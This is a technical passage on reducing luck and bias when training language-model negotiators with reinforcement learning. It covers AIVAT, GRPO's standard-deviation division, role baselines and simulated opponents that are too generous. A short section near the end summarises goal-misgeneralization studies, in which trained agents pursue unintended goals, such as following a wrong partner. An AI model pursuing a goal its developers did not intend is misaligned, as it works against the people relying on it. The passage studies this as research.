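Leakage can also make an agent learn the wrong behavior. Suppose buyers no longer have fixed types, and each decides how to treat the seller after reading its first message. A careful seller always gets generous treatment and sells at 57. A careless seller gets it only half the time, selling at 58 with it and at 50 without it. Careful play now earns 7 points on average and careless play earns 4. If the seller plays each way half the time, the correct average update is −0.75, which strongly favors careful play.

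Now suppose the trainer regards generous treatment as luck, and subtracts from each sale's result the average for all sales with the same treatment. Generously treated sales average 7.33 points, because two-thirds of them are careful sales worth 7 and the rest are careless sales worth 8. The careless ones score +0.67 and the careful ones −0.33. All the sales with tough treatment are careless and earn nothing, so they match their average and score 0. The average update is now +0.17, and the seller learns to reveal its limit.

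More episodes would not help, because the baseline subtracts the credit that careful play should get for making the buyer generous. It leaves in the extra point that careless play earns once the buyer has decided to be generous.

Mesnard and colleagues give a correction for hindsight information that depends on the action. It multiplies the baseline by the action's probability under the policy, divided by its probability given the hindsight information. This makes the average update correct again, but it can add enough noise to cancel the benefit. The correction also requires that the information never rule out an action. That requirement fails here because tough treatment never follows careful play, so observing tough treatment rules out careful play.

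In a negotiation, the safe facts are those settled before the talks began, which are also the ones a critic can use. Even a guess about the buyer's type is risky if it comes from the transcript, because the guess can depend on the seller's conduct even though the type does not. For example, a tough buyer who never learned the seller's limit had no chance to exploit it, and might look generous to someone reading the conversation.

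### Measuring skill at poker

Luck also makes it hard to measure how good a finished policy is. *A General Framework for Reducing Variance in Agent Evaluation* (White, 2010) gives the example of a blackjack program that makes the best possible play and loses to an unlucky deal. Someone judging the program by that loss might change a strategy that was right.

A standard remedy is a control variate, a quantity with a known average that a researcher subtracts from a noisy measurement to make it less noisy. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, write the adjusted measurement as

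$$\hat v = v - c\,(w - \omega)$$

where $v$ is the result, $w$ is the control variate, $\omega$ is its known average and $c$ is any constant. The adjustment averages zero, so the average of $\hat v$ is correct. With the best choice of $c$, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between $v$ and $w$.

In the original bargaining example, let $w$ be 1 for a generous buyer and 0 for a tough one. If half the buyers are generous, $\omega$ is ½ and the best $c$ is 5.5, the gap between the seller's average results with the two types. The adjustment subtracts 2.75 points from every sale to a generous buyer and adds 2.75 to every sale to a tough one. For the half-and-half seller, the variance falls from 9.69 to 2.13, so measuring its average result takes less than a quarter as many sales.

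In poker, every card dealt is a chance event with known probabilities. *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* (Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues, 2006) uses a hand between two players, Alice and Bob, to explain how to use these probabilities. Alice holds a pair of jacks and Bob holds a six and a five. Alice raises and Bob calls. The first three shared cards include two sixes, which gives Bob three of a kind. Bob only calls Alice's next bet, then raises on the following round. On the last round, Alice checks instead of betting, then calls Bob's bet. Bob wins nine small bets (the betting unit of the early rounds).

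Alice nevertheless played better. She had a large advantage before the shared cards appeared, and an unlucky deal reversed it. Bob gave up part of a bet by not raising when the sixes came, though he may have been setting a trap. By playing cautiously at the end, Alice lost two small bets less than a player with her cards normally would.

DIVAT, a tool for limit Texas hold'em (a form of poker with fixed bet sizes), puts numbers on such judgments. It estimates the value of each position by assuming that both players follow a simple, sensible betting rule. For each deal of cards, it subtracts the estimated value after the deal from the hand's result and adds the average estimated value over all the cards that could have been dealt. This is the same as subtracting nature's advantages in Pan and Schölkopf's identity. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that the adjusted result remains correct on average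 however poor the value estimates are, although better estimates remove more noise.

When a program played itself, DIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 4.9 to 2.1 small bets per hand, so 5.7 times fewer hands gave the same accuracy. In a match between a human expert and the program, the same accuracy needed 7.2 times fewer hands. It took about 800 hands to show that the expert was ahead using raw winnings, and about 100 using DIVAT.

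A tool that preceded DIVAT compared each decision with the best play if all the cards had been face up. Billings and Kan (2006), in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, describe a hand in which one player, Alfred, bets on the last round with what looks like the winning hand, but the last card has just given his opponent a better one. The older tool counts the bet as a mistake, even though nothing Alfred could see gave him a reason not to make it. Billings and Kan found that the tool's assessments did not reliably predict later results. DIVAT also uses the hidden cards, but to measure luck, and it does not score decisions as if the players had known those cards.

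### Treating a known player as chance

DIVAT leaves in the luck from the players' own random choices, which matters because good poker players have to be unpredictable. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) also removes part of this luck, by treating any player whose strategy is known as another source of chance. If a program bluffs 20% of the time, AIVAT can compare the bluff's estimated value with the average over everything the program might have done. It also averages over the other cards the program could have held, since the opponent could not see the program's cards and would have acted the same way.

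How much this helps depends on the value estimates. In an earlier version of the paper, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) tested AIVAT on a small poker game with nearly perfect estimates, and it cut the standard deviation by 99.8%. The reduction was 75% against an opponent who called or raised at random, which the estimates did not anticipate. In no-limit Texas hold'em, where the estimates were rough, the standard deviation fell by 69%, from 26.0 to 8.1 chips per hand. The 2018 version reports an 85% reduction for a match against human professionals, so the same conclusion required 44 times fewer games.

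Two matches from the winter of 2016–17 show the practical difference. The program DeepStack played professionals with AIVAT used to evaluate the results, and a few hours against one player could be enough for a statistically significant result. Libratus's match against four professionals used simpler corrections, and it took nearly three weeks of full days to establish that the program had beaten them as a group.

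AIVAT can change the apparent winner. Kim and Sandholm examine the 10,000 hands that the program Pluribus played against groups of five professionals. By raw winnings, Pluribus lost 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 88. After AIVAT's corrections, it won 48 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 25. Without access to Pluribus's strategy, the corrections could cover only the cards, and a value function learned from past hands reduced the standard error only from 88 to 85. A developer testing its own language model has access to the model's strategy, because it can compute how likely the model was to write each message.

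The average is guaranteed to be correct only if the value estimates are fixed before anyone sees the results. To show this, Kim and Sandholm deliberately fitted the estimates to the Pluribus data. They could then "prove", with overwhelming statistical significance, that each of the 14 players had won, and also that each had lost. Schulman and colleagues warn about the same kind of error in a critic that memorizes its training episodes.

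### Replaying the same deal

A simpler way to cancel luck is to give both competitors the same luck. In duplicate bridge, several pairs of players take turns with the same cards against the same opponents, and each pair is scored only by comparison with the others. Two computer programs can play the same poker hands again with seats swapped, because they can forget the first game. People would remember the cards, so two people can take one seat each. Overcoming Bias' *Clever Controls* describes a match between a program and two professionals, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami, who played in separate rooms. Eslami received the cards that the program held against Laak, and the program received Laak's. When one of the two men had the weaker hand, the other had the stronger one, and the organizers compared their combined chips with the program's.

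The benefit in the bargaining example is easy to calculate. Suppose a researcher wants to measure how much more careful play earns than careless play. With a separately drawn buyer for each sale, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances, $16 + 2.25 = 18.25$. If both policies face the same buyer, the luck they share cancels:

$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y) = 16 + 2.25 - 12 = 6.25$$

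The true difference is 1.5 points. To get a standard error of half that, the researcher needs 33 pairs of sales with separate buyers, but only 12 with shared buyers.

The remaining variance comes from the interaction, because the difference still depends on which buyer the pair shares. Sharing buyers would not help a researcher who recorded only which policy did better, because each policy would still win half the time.

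Pairing can also make a comparison noisier if the buyers who are good for one policy are bad for the other. The covariance between the two policies' results is then negative, so testing them on separate buyers would be less noisy.

The same cancellation can help during training. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) describes a task in which the agent's first action leads either to a reward that depends on its last action, 98 steps later, or to an early coin toss worth half as much on average. The paper reports that its method did better than all the other methods when rewards were very noisy, because noise that affects an action and its alternative equally cancels out when the two are compared.

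### Replay with a language-model opponent

A deck of cards can be put in order before a game starts, but a language-model buyer makes a random choice with every word. A trainer who runs the buyer model can fix the random numbers it uses, so that it always gives the same reply to the same message. But the two sellers send different messages, so the same random numbers select from different probabilities, and the replies soon have little in common. Billings and Kan describe a similar problem in duplicate poker, where later actions are no longer comparable once one player folds a hand that another continues.

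Even the same message may not get the same reply. A company that hosts a model may not let customers fix its random numbers, and may update the model between two tests. Tiny rounding differences can also change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, after which the conversations diverge. Making the buyer always choose its most likely word would remove the random draws, but the buyer might then bargain differently from the one the seller will meet.

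A trainer can reliably repeat only the setup, which consists of the item, the reservation prices, the buyer's private instructions and, for a model it runs itself, the exact version. How much this helps depends on how far the setup determines the buyer's behavior. Suppose half the buyers are still generous overall, but two conversations with the same setup produce the same type of buyer only three times in four. The variance of the difference is then 12.25, and the researcher needs 22 pairs instead of 12. If the setup had no influence on the type, the number would go back to 33. The setup's influence also matters when several training attempts share an opponent, as they can in the group-based methods of the next section.

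AIVAT's approach avoids replay. The trainer could sample alternative replies from the buyer model, as with Q-boosting, and replace the estimated value of the actual reply with the average estimated value of the sampled ones. The buyer would not have to repeat itself, and the average result would stay correct as long as the value estimates were fixed in advance. With a human buyer, the trainer cannot sample the replies that the person might have given, so it can remove only the luck in the seller's own choices and in the setup.

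## Group-relative advantages in language-model training

Using a critic to train a language model usually means training and running a second language model. Group-relative methods avoid this by sampling several rollouts from the same prompt and using the group's average reward as the baseline. The best known is GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, where the only randomness comes from the model's own sampling. In a negotiation, the other side's responses add more randomness. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, can then cause a seller to learn the wrong policy even if the training buyers match the market exactly.

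### How GRPO scores a rollout

1. The trainer samples a group of $G$ rollouts from one prompt.
2. Each rollout $i$ ends with an outcome reward $R_i$.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

4. Every token that the model wrote in rollout $i$ gets the advantage $\hat A_i$.

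Suppose a group contains four sales, one of each kind. The careless sales earn 8 points with the generous buyer and 0 with the tough one, and the careful sales earn 7 and 4. The mean is 4.75 and the standard deviation is 3.11, so the careless sales get advantages of +1.04 and −1.53, and the careful sales get +0.72 and −0.24. Every word the seller wrote in the lucky careless dialogue gets the highest advantage, including the message that gave away its limit.

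The group mean isn't quite a proper baseline, because it includes the rollout's own reward and therefore depends on the action. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each rollout with the average of the others instead, and doesn't divide by the standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

The first sale now scores $8 - (0+7+4)/3 = 4.33$. Murphy shows that this score is always $G/(G-1)$ times the difference from the full group mean. Subtracting the full mean therefore shrinks the average update, by an eighth in a group of eight, but does not change its direction.

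### What a shared prompt holds fixed

In a math problem, a shared prompt fixes everything except the model's own words. In a negotiation, it fixes the item and the seller's reservation price and instructions. Reusing the buyer's private instructions also fixes the buyer's reservation price and part of its behavior, but the words the buyer model samples can still vary.

If each rollout meets a separately drawn buyer, the group mean approaches the value baseline of 4.75 as the group grows, and the advantage still includes all the luck of the buyer's type. If the whole group meets one type of buyer, the mean approaches 7.5 or 2, depending on the type. These two values are the same as COMA's baselines, and the trainer estimates them without a critic.

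Sharing a buyer has a disadvantage, though, because the whole group then contains only one draw of the buyer's type. Sakib gives a counterexample to the general claim that sharing the environment's random draws reduces noise, and the running example provides another. With leave-one-out scores and a seller that plays carelessly half the time, eight rollouts give these variances:

| Arrangement of eight rollouts | Variance of the average update |
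|---|---|
| One group, a separate buyer for each rollout | 0.33 |
| One group, one shared type of buyer | 0.41 |
| Two groups of four, one type each | 0.24 |
| Four groups of two, one type each | 0.23 |

Several small groups, each with its own shared buyer, work best here. One large group with a single buyer works worse than not sharing at all.

Training on game results alone can be very unstable when other language models take part. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained one player in games such as Werewolf, where players try to identify a hidden team. The other players were fixed language models, and the reward was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at about 0.38. Zhang and colleagues attribute such swings partly to the fact that other players'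 responses also affect the result. The reward curves don't show how much of the instability comes from this and how much from the general difficulty of learning a long game from one number.

### How the division changes what the seller learns

Suppose each group meets one type of buyer, and half its rollouts are careless and half are careful. With a generous buyer, careless rollouts get a reward of 8 and careful ones get 7. The mean is 7.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for careless rollouts and −1 for careful ones. With a tough buyer, careless rollouts get 0 and careful ones get 4. The mean and standard deviation are both 2, so the advantage is −1 for careless rollouts and +1 for careful ones.

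After the division, a one-point gain from disclosure counts as much as a four-point loss. If a fraction $q$ of the buyers is generous, the average score for careless play is $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$, which is positive when $q$ is above 50%. But careless play earns $8q$ points on average and careful play earns $7q + 4(1-q)$, so careless play earns more only when $q$ is above 80%.

Take a market where 60% of buyers are generous. Careless play earns 4.8 points a sale and careful play earns 5.8:

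| Score for careless play | Generous buyer (60%) | Tough buyer (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtracted only | +0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Mean subtracted, then divided | +1 | −1 | +0.2 |

Omitting the division restores the right sign. The average score without it is $0.5q - 2(1-q)$, which changes sign at exactly 80%.

Larger groups don't help as long as each group has one type of buyer. With $k$ careless rollouts in a group of $G$, careless play has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ with a generous buyer and minus the same amount with a tough one, so the sizes of the gain and the loss have no effect. In the 60% market, the seller learns to disclose every time and loses a point a sale. In the original market, where half the buyers are generous, the advantages average to zero, even though careful play earns 1.5 points more.

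The error resembles that of training against opponents who are too generous. The division gives each generous group four times the weight of a tough one, relative to their true stakes. A seller trained in a market where 60% of buyers are generous therefore learns what would be right if 86% were. In this case the trainer can correct the error by changing the estimator, because the buyers are representative.

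Drawing a separate buyer for each rollout reduces the bias, but only in larger groups. If the seller plays carelessly half the time in the 60% market, the average update is +0.05 with groups of two and +0.02 with groups of four, both toward carelessness. With very large groups, the average update is −0.08, which correctly favors careful play, because every group has nearly the same standard deviation and dividing by it only rescales the update. With two rollouts, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between them, regardless of the buyers.

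### Published evidence on the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, criticized dividing by the standard deviation when training on mathematics problems. They call the effect a difficulty bias, because questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong have a small standard deviation and so get extra weight. The generous buyers in the running example correspond to those questions. Liu and colleagues also object that GRPO divides each rollout's update by its length, which favors short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones. Their version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that they trained with it on mathematics problems produced much shorter wrong answers than one trained with ordinary GRPO.

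The closest published match to the bargaining example is *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025), which trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so honest probabilities earn the most on average. All the answers in a group were scored against the same observed outcome, much as all the rollouts above meet the same type of buyer.

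In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, GRPO pushed every prediction to an extreme. The model gave the highest probability available, 99%, to anything that happened more than half the time, and the lowest, 1%, to anything that happened less often. Bereket and Leskovec then trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies:

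| Method | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, gene data | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO with a critic | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy barely changed, so a trainer who checked only whether the model picked the likelier outcome would have missed the problem. The mechanism is the same as the seller's. Once the model leans toward "yes", its sampled predictions earn very different rewards when the answer is "no", and dividing by this larger spread shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. The model then becomes more confident, which increases the spread further.

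Recent work confirms that the problem isn't limited to probabilities. *GradAlign* (2026) constructs a case with three actions and fixed rewards in which groups of two give the wrong average direction. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) finds that the distortion doesn't shrink steadily as groups get larger. With a reward for diverse answers, dividing by the standard deviation moved the point where training settles by up to 0.19, and trained 9-billion-parameter models settled within 0.01 of the predicted point. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains a forecasting agent with GRPO, omits the division to avoid this distortion. It proves that the division leaves the best forecast unchanged only if the standard deviation is the same for every possible outcome. The generous and tough groups above, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, fail that condition.

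Still, the division often does little harm. If $p$ is the success rate on one prompt and rewards are 0 or 1, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that in large groups GRPO follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$. This quantity rises whenever $p$ does, so the update still improves the answer to that prompt. The division changes the relative weights of different prompts, but a model that can tell the prompts apart can learn a good answer to each. The seller, however, can't tell generous buyers from tough ones when it chooses its first message, so it needs one policy for both, and the weights determine which policy it learns.

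Studies of noise support a similar conclusion. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division helped when rewards were noisy and close together, but made little difference on mathematics problems with exact answers. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the division makes updates especially noisy for prompts whose rewards hardly vary. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, found that training worked about equally well with and without the division when rewards within a group stayed varied.

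For negotiation, the safest choice seems to be subtracting the group's mean reward without dividing by the group's standard deviation. A trainer who wants updates of a steady size can divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Every group then has the same divisor, so the division doesn't favor generous buyers.

### When successes are rare

*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when few rollouts in a group succeed. One copy of a model edited a short passage in a partly finished solution to make it misleading, and another copy tried to reach the right answer anyway. Each group contained 64 continuations of the same corrupted text.

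If each continuation succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ contains at least one success with probability $1 - (1-p)^G$. At a success rate of 1%, that is 47% for a group of 64 and 8% for a group of eight. A group with no successes provides no training signal, because every reward equals the group mean. With $k$ successes, each success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$, so a single success among 64 gets +7.9 and each failure gets −0.13.

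The update is then the difference between what the successful rollouts had in common and what the failed ones had in common. Li and colleagues derive its squared signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_1)/k + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_0)/(G-k)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average gradient terms of successful and failed rollouts, and $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_1)$ and $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_0)$ measure how much the individual terms vary around those averages. When only one rollout succeeds, there are no other successes to average out its chance features, and every token in it gets the same large advantage.

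The division gives these unreliable groups more influence over training, though it doesn't change the ratio within a group. A group with one success in 64 contributes about 6% as much as a group with 32 successes without the division, and 25% as much with it.

The same arithmetic applies to a seller that has almost stopped probing. Suppose the seller discloses the limit in 63 of 64 rollouts and probes in one. The probing rollout gets an advantage of +7.9 if the group's buyer is tough and −7.9 if the buyer is generous. Whether the seller ever returns to probing can therefore depend on which buyers it meets in those few attempts.

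To make successes more common, Li and colleagues also trained the model to imitate short corrections that it had written after seeing both the correct and the corrupted passage. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy after corruption rose from 9.8% to 26.3% with self-play alone, and to 78.5% with the corrections. This method is hard to apply to bargaining, which has no correct passage to show the model. If the trainer used the most profitable dialogues instead, the seller would again learn to imitate lucky dialogues.

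### Separate baselines for each role

In self-play, one model can take both sides of a game, and some roles are simply easier than others. In Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, a language model plays tic-tac-toe, a small version of poker called Kuhn poker, and a simple negotiation game against itself. Each game is zero-sum, so one side's reward is minus the other's. SPIRAL keeps a running average $b_{G,p}$ of the results for each game $G$ and role $p$, and subtracts it from the result:

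$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)\, R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how slowly the average changes. Without these baselines, the model's reasoning before its moves shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its average score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With them, the score rose from 40% to 47%. The comparison also covers a single baseline shared by both sides, because the average over both roles in a zero-sum game is always zero, which makes a shared baseline the same as no baseline.

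A role baseline removes the luck of being given the better side, but not the luck of meeting a generous buyer. In the running example, the seller averages 4.75 points and the buyer gets the other 5.25, so the roles are nearly equal. Using a shared baseline of 5 instead of the seller's own average would raise the variance only from 2.28 to 2.30.

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, also use a separate baseline for each role, and add advantages for each turn. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. For each turn $k$, MARSHAL adds up the rewards from that turn to the end of the game, then subtracts the average of all such sums for the same role:

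$$A_k = \sum_{j \ge k} r_j - \mathrm{mean}(\mathbf{R}^p)$$

A turn is then no longer rewarded or penalized for points that came before it. The order of the steps matters because rescaling each reward before adding them up, as an earlier approach did, treats small bonuses and final scores as if they came from the same distribution. MARSHAL also does not divide by the standard deviation.

The benefit depends on having rewards during the game. Hanabi gives a point for each card played correctly, but tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker reward the game's result only at the end. In those two games, the sums differ between turns only because of small rewards for valid formatting and short answers. In a negotiation with only an outcome reward, every turn would get the same advantage, as in GRPO, and the lucky disclosure would still get credit for the high price.

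Yuan and colleagues call both turn-level advantages and role baselines essential, but their results are mixed. The model trained on Kuhn poker with both changes scored 64 as first player and 62 as second player at Leduc hold'em, a larger poker game it had not trained on. It scored only 32 and 31 without turn-level advantages, and 36 and 22 without role baselines. In Kuhn poker, however, removing turn-level advantages raised the first player's score from 79 to 92. Separating the roles made less difference in Hanabi, where both players earn about the same.

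Neither method's baseline can compensate for training against too narrow a range of opponents. When Liu and colleagues trained a model against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite instead of itself, its win rate against that opponent rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores improved less than with self-play. MARSHAL's fixed-opponent version did better than self-play at tic-tac-toe and worse at Connect Four, which it had not trained on. The version trained on Kuhn poker against a fixed opponent scored zero in all the other games.

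### Learning from individual turns

Another approach is to teach the model what its actions lead to. *TAPO* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) alternates ordinary GRPO updates with updates that train the same model to predict the next observation from the current one and the action taken. In an online shop, for example, the model predicts the page that appears after a click. The prediction updates use rollouts that GRPO has already collected, including failed ones.

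TAPO raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 56.8% to 66.2% in a simulated shop and from 72.8% to 76.4% on household tasks. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the rates rose from 66.1% to 73.7% and from 77.6% to 83.6%. The method leaves the advantages unchanged, so a lucky careless sale would still score as highly as before. It might instead help a seller by teaching it to predict the buyer's reply, which is the next observation in a negotiation. Its training data would show tough buyers offering 50 after a disclosure as often as they really do. Because TAPO keeps the failures, it avoids the selection problem of learning only from successful episodes. Li and colleagues did not test it against other negotiators.

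To change the advantages themselves, a trainer can compare rollouts from an intermediate turn. GiGPO, which compares what followed from states that several rollouts share, adds the result of that comparison to the advantage of the whole rollout:

$$A = A_{\text{rollout}} + \omega\, A_{\text{step}}$$

The number $\omega$ sets the weight of the step advantage. The step advantage works in a simulated shop, where many rollouts reach the same page. Two negotiations rarely contain the same messages, so a trainer has to create the shared state by saving a conversation and sampling several continuations from it. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues did this with their corrupted solutions, and the C3 method did it with teams of models. The idea predates language-model training. Sakib traces it to the "vine" version of TRPO, a 2015 policy gradient method that compared actions under the same random numbers.

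The continuations in a group share everything before the saved turn, so its effect cancels out. If the buyer has already turned out to be generous, for instance, all the continuations benefit equally. But luck in the buyer's later replies still affects the comparison. The comparison also does not evaluate messages before the saved turn, so a trainer who saves conversations only after the opening message can never teach the seller whether to disclose its limit in that message.

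As with C3, the trainer must also restore the buyer's private instructions. *OSCC* (2026), a method for games with hidden information, checks that every rollout in a group starts from the same point and that each branch has its own random numbers for the agent's choices.

### Groups compared with critics

The methods differ in cost and in the luck they remove:

| Baseline | Extra cost | Luck it can remove |
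|---|---|---|
| Group mean, separate buyers | Several rollouts per prompt | The item and the seller's reservation price |
| Group mean, shared buyer setup | The same, plus control of the buyer | Also the buyer's reservation price and anything else the setup decides about the buyer |
| Running average for each role | Almost none | The average advantage of a role |
| Group from a saved turn | New continuations at each chosen turn | Everything that happened before the turn |
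| Critic that reads the conversation | A second model | Whatever the conversation so far predicts |
| Critic that also knows the buyer's type | The same, plus hidden information | Also the luck of the buyer's type |

A critic needs only one rollout per prompt and can give a different value at every turn, which a group mean for whole rollouts can't. But it has to learn those values, and its errors can bias the update when the estimate relies on its predictions. Group means need no learning and don't have this bias if the advantages aren't divided by the group's standard deviation. In Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, where each answer was a single decision, leave-one-out and PPO with a critic did equally well. An accurate critic would be more useful in long negotiations, but the learned critic did poorly in the C3 experiments, which suggests that accuracy is hard to achieve in dialogue.

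Some methods combine group-relative advantages with a learned value model. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization*, Xia, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a language model for six-player poker with GRPO, but replaced the chips won with a learned model's prediction of long-term value. This removes the luck of the cards to the extent that the predictions are accurate, but any prediction error becomes part of what the agent learns to maximize. Their theory also keeps a separate learner for each kind of opponent behavior, so that results against one kind don't disturb the policy for another. A seller could use separate learners only if it could predict the buyer's type before sending its first message.

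Their agent won 15.8 big blinds per 100 hands, compared with 5.6 for an agent trained with PPO. The test used 10,000 hands. Over that many hands, the raw winnings of the poker program Pluribus had a standard error of 8.8 big blinds per 100. If the noise was similar here, a lead of 10 could easily be luck.

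## When the training opponents are too generous

Better advantage estimates can't correct for training opponents that are more generous than the ones the agent will meet later. The trainer has to change the opponents or how much each result counts.

### The break-even point

In the running example, careless play earns more than careful play only when over 80% of buyers are generous:

| Generous buyers | Careless seller | Careful seller | Gain from care |
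|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 5.5 | +1.5 |
| 80% | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0 |
| 90% | 7.2 | 6.7 | −0.5 |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | −1 |

If carelessness gains $c$ points with a generous buyer and loses $l$ points with a tough one, it raises the average score only when the share of generous buyers exceeds $l/(l+c)$, which is 4/5 in this example.

Suppose a seller that discloses half the time starts training in a market where 90% of buyers are generous. As it learns to disclose every time, its training average rises from 6.95 to 7.2. The training results don't show that the average it would earn in a market where half the buyers are generous falls from 4.75 to 4 over the same period.

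A trainer who knows the market's true mix of buyers, and can tell which buyers are tough, can correct for the generous training mix by reweighting the sales. Sales to generous buyers get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and sales to tough buyers get 0.5/0.1, or 5. The average update is then right for the market, though 100 weighted sales provide only about as much information as 36 ordinary ones. Reweighting can't help if the training set contains no tough buyers.

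### Policies that training cannot tell apart

Sometimes the wrong policy earns the same outcome reward in training as a better one, so training favors neither. Suppose all the training buyers are generous and two sellers both reveal their limits. One accepts any offer, while the other refuses an offer of 50 and asks for more. Generous buyers never offer 50, so both sellers earn 8 points every time. They behave differently only when they face a tough buyer.

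Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) study failures of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Several policies can do well in training but behave differently elsewhere, and which one the system learns depends on its built-in tendencies and on chance. In goal misgeneralization, the agent keeps its abilities in the new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal, even though the training feedback was correct.

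In their example closest to bargaining, an agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and a bot that knew the order often accompanied it in training. The agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it too and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent could observe its own penalties throughout, but it had never needed to check whether its partner's order was right.

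In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

A few tough buyers would not have the same effect on the careless seller. Going to the coin is right in every level, so the agent gives up nothing by learning it. Similarly, a seller loses nothing by refusing an offer of 50 from a generous buyer, so a few tough buyers could be enough to teach it to refuse. But the seller loses a point each time it probes a generous buyer, and it learns to probe only if more than 20% of its buyers are tough. The careless seller trained with 10% tough buyers is not a clear case of goal misgeneralization, because it has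 learned the behavior that scores highest in training.

### How training opponents become generous

When a single model plays the buyer in training, the seller adapts to that model's habits. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, Gemini-2.5-Flash closed deals quickly as a buyer, after 5.72 rounds on average, and captured less of the surplus. A seller trained only against it could learn tactics that work on buyers that settle quickly. Tabacof and Joglekar's small seller similarly gained mostly against one model family.

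The training setting can also make an opponent easier. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports that a negotiator trained in isolated negotiations made far fewer matches once rival agents competed with it for scarce demand. Training the same architecture against rivals prevented that collapse, but the new version failed in deployment because some of its inputs took different values than they had in training.

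Training against limited opponents can still produce a strategy that works against others. The buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* scored 0.408 against a GPT-5.4 seller that was absent from its training, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.182 as the buyer.

Language models may also be accommodating by default. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) found that language-model negotiators often respond to what the other side values without securing gains in return, and that sellers are more accommodating than buyers. The agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. A buyer trained against such sellers could learn that an extreme opening offer is enough to get a good deal.

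Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative, and when the service agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. This "easy mode" made the agent succeed more often than it did with people. More capable models were not reliably more realistic customers.

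*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested what this does to training. The researchers trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with GRPO, changing only the simulated user. The copy trained with a language model playing the user earned higher rewards from that partner, but in a study with 283 people, it won only 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant. A copy trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58.1%. The experiment isolates the effect of the training partner, though it tested general assistants rather than negotiators.

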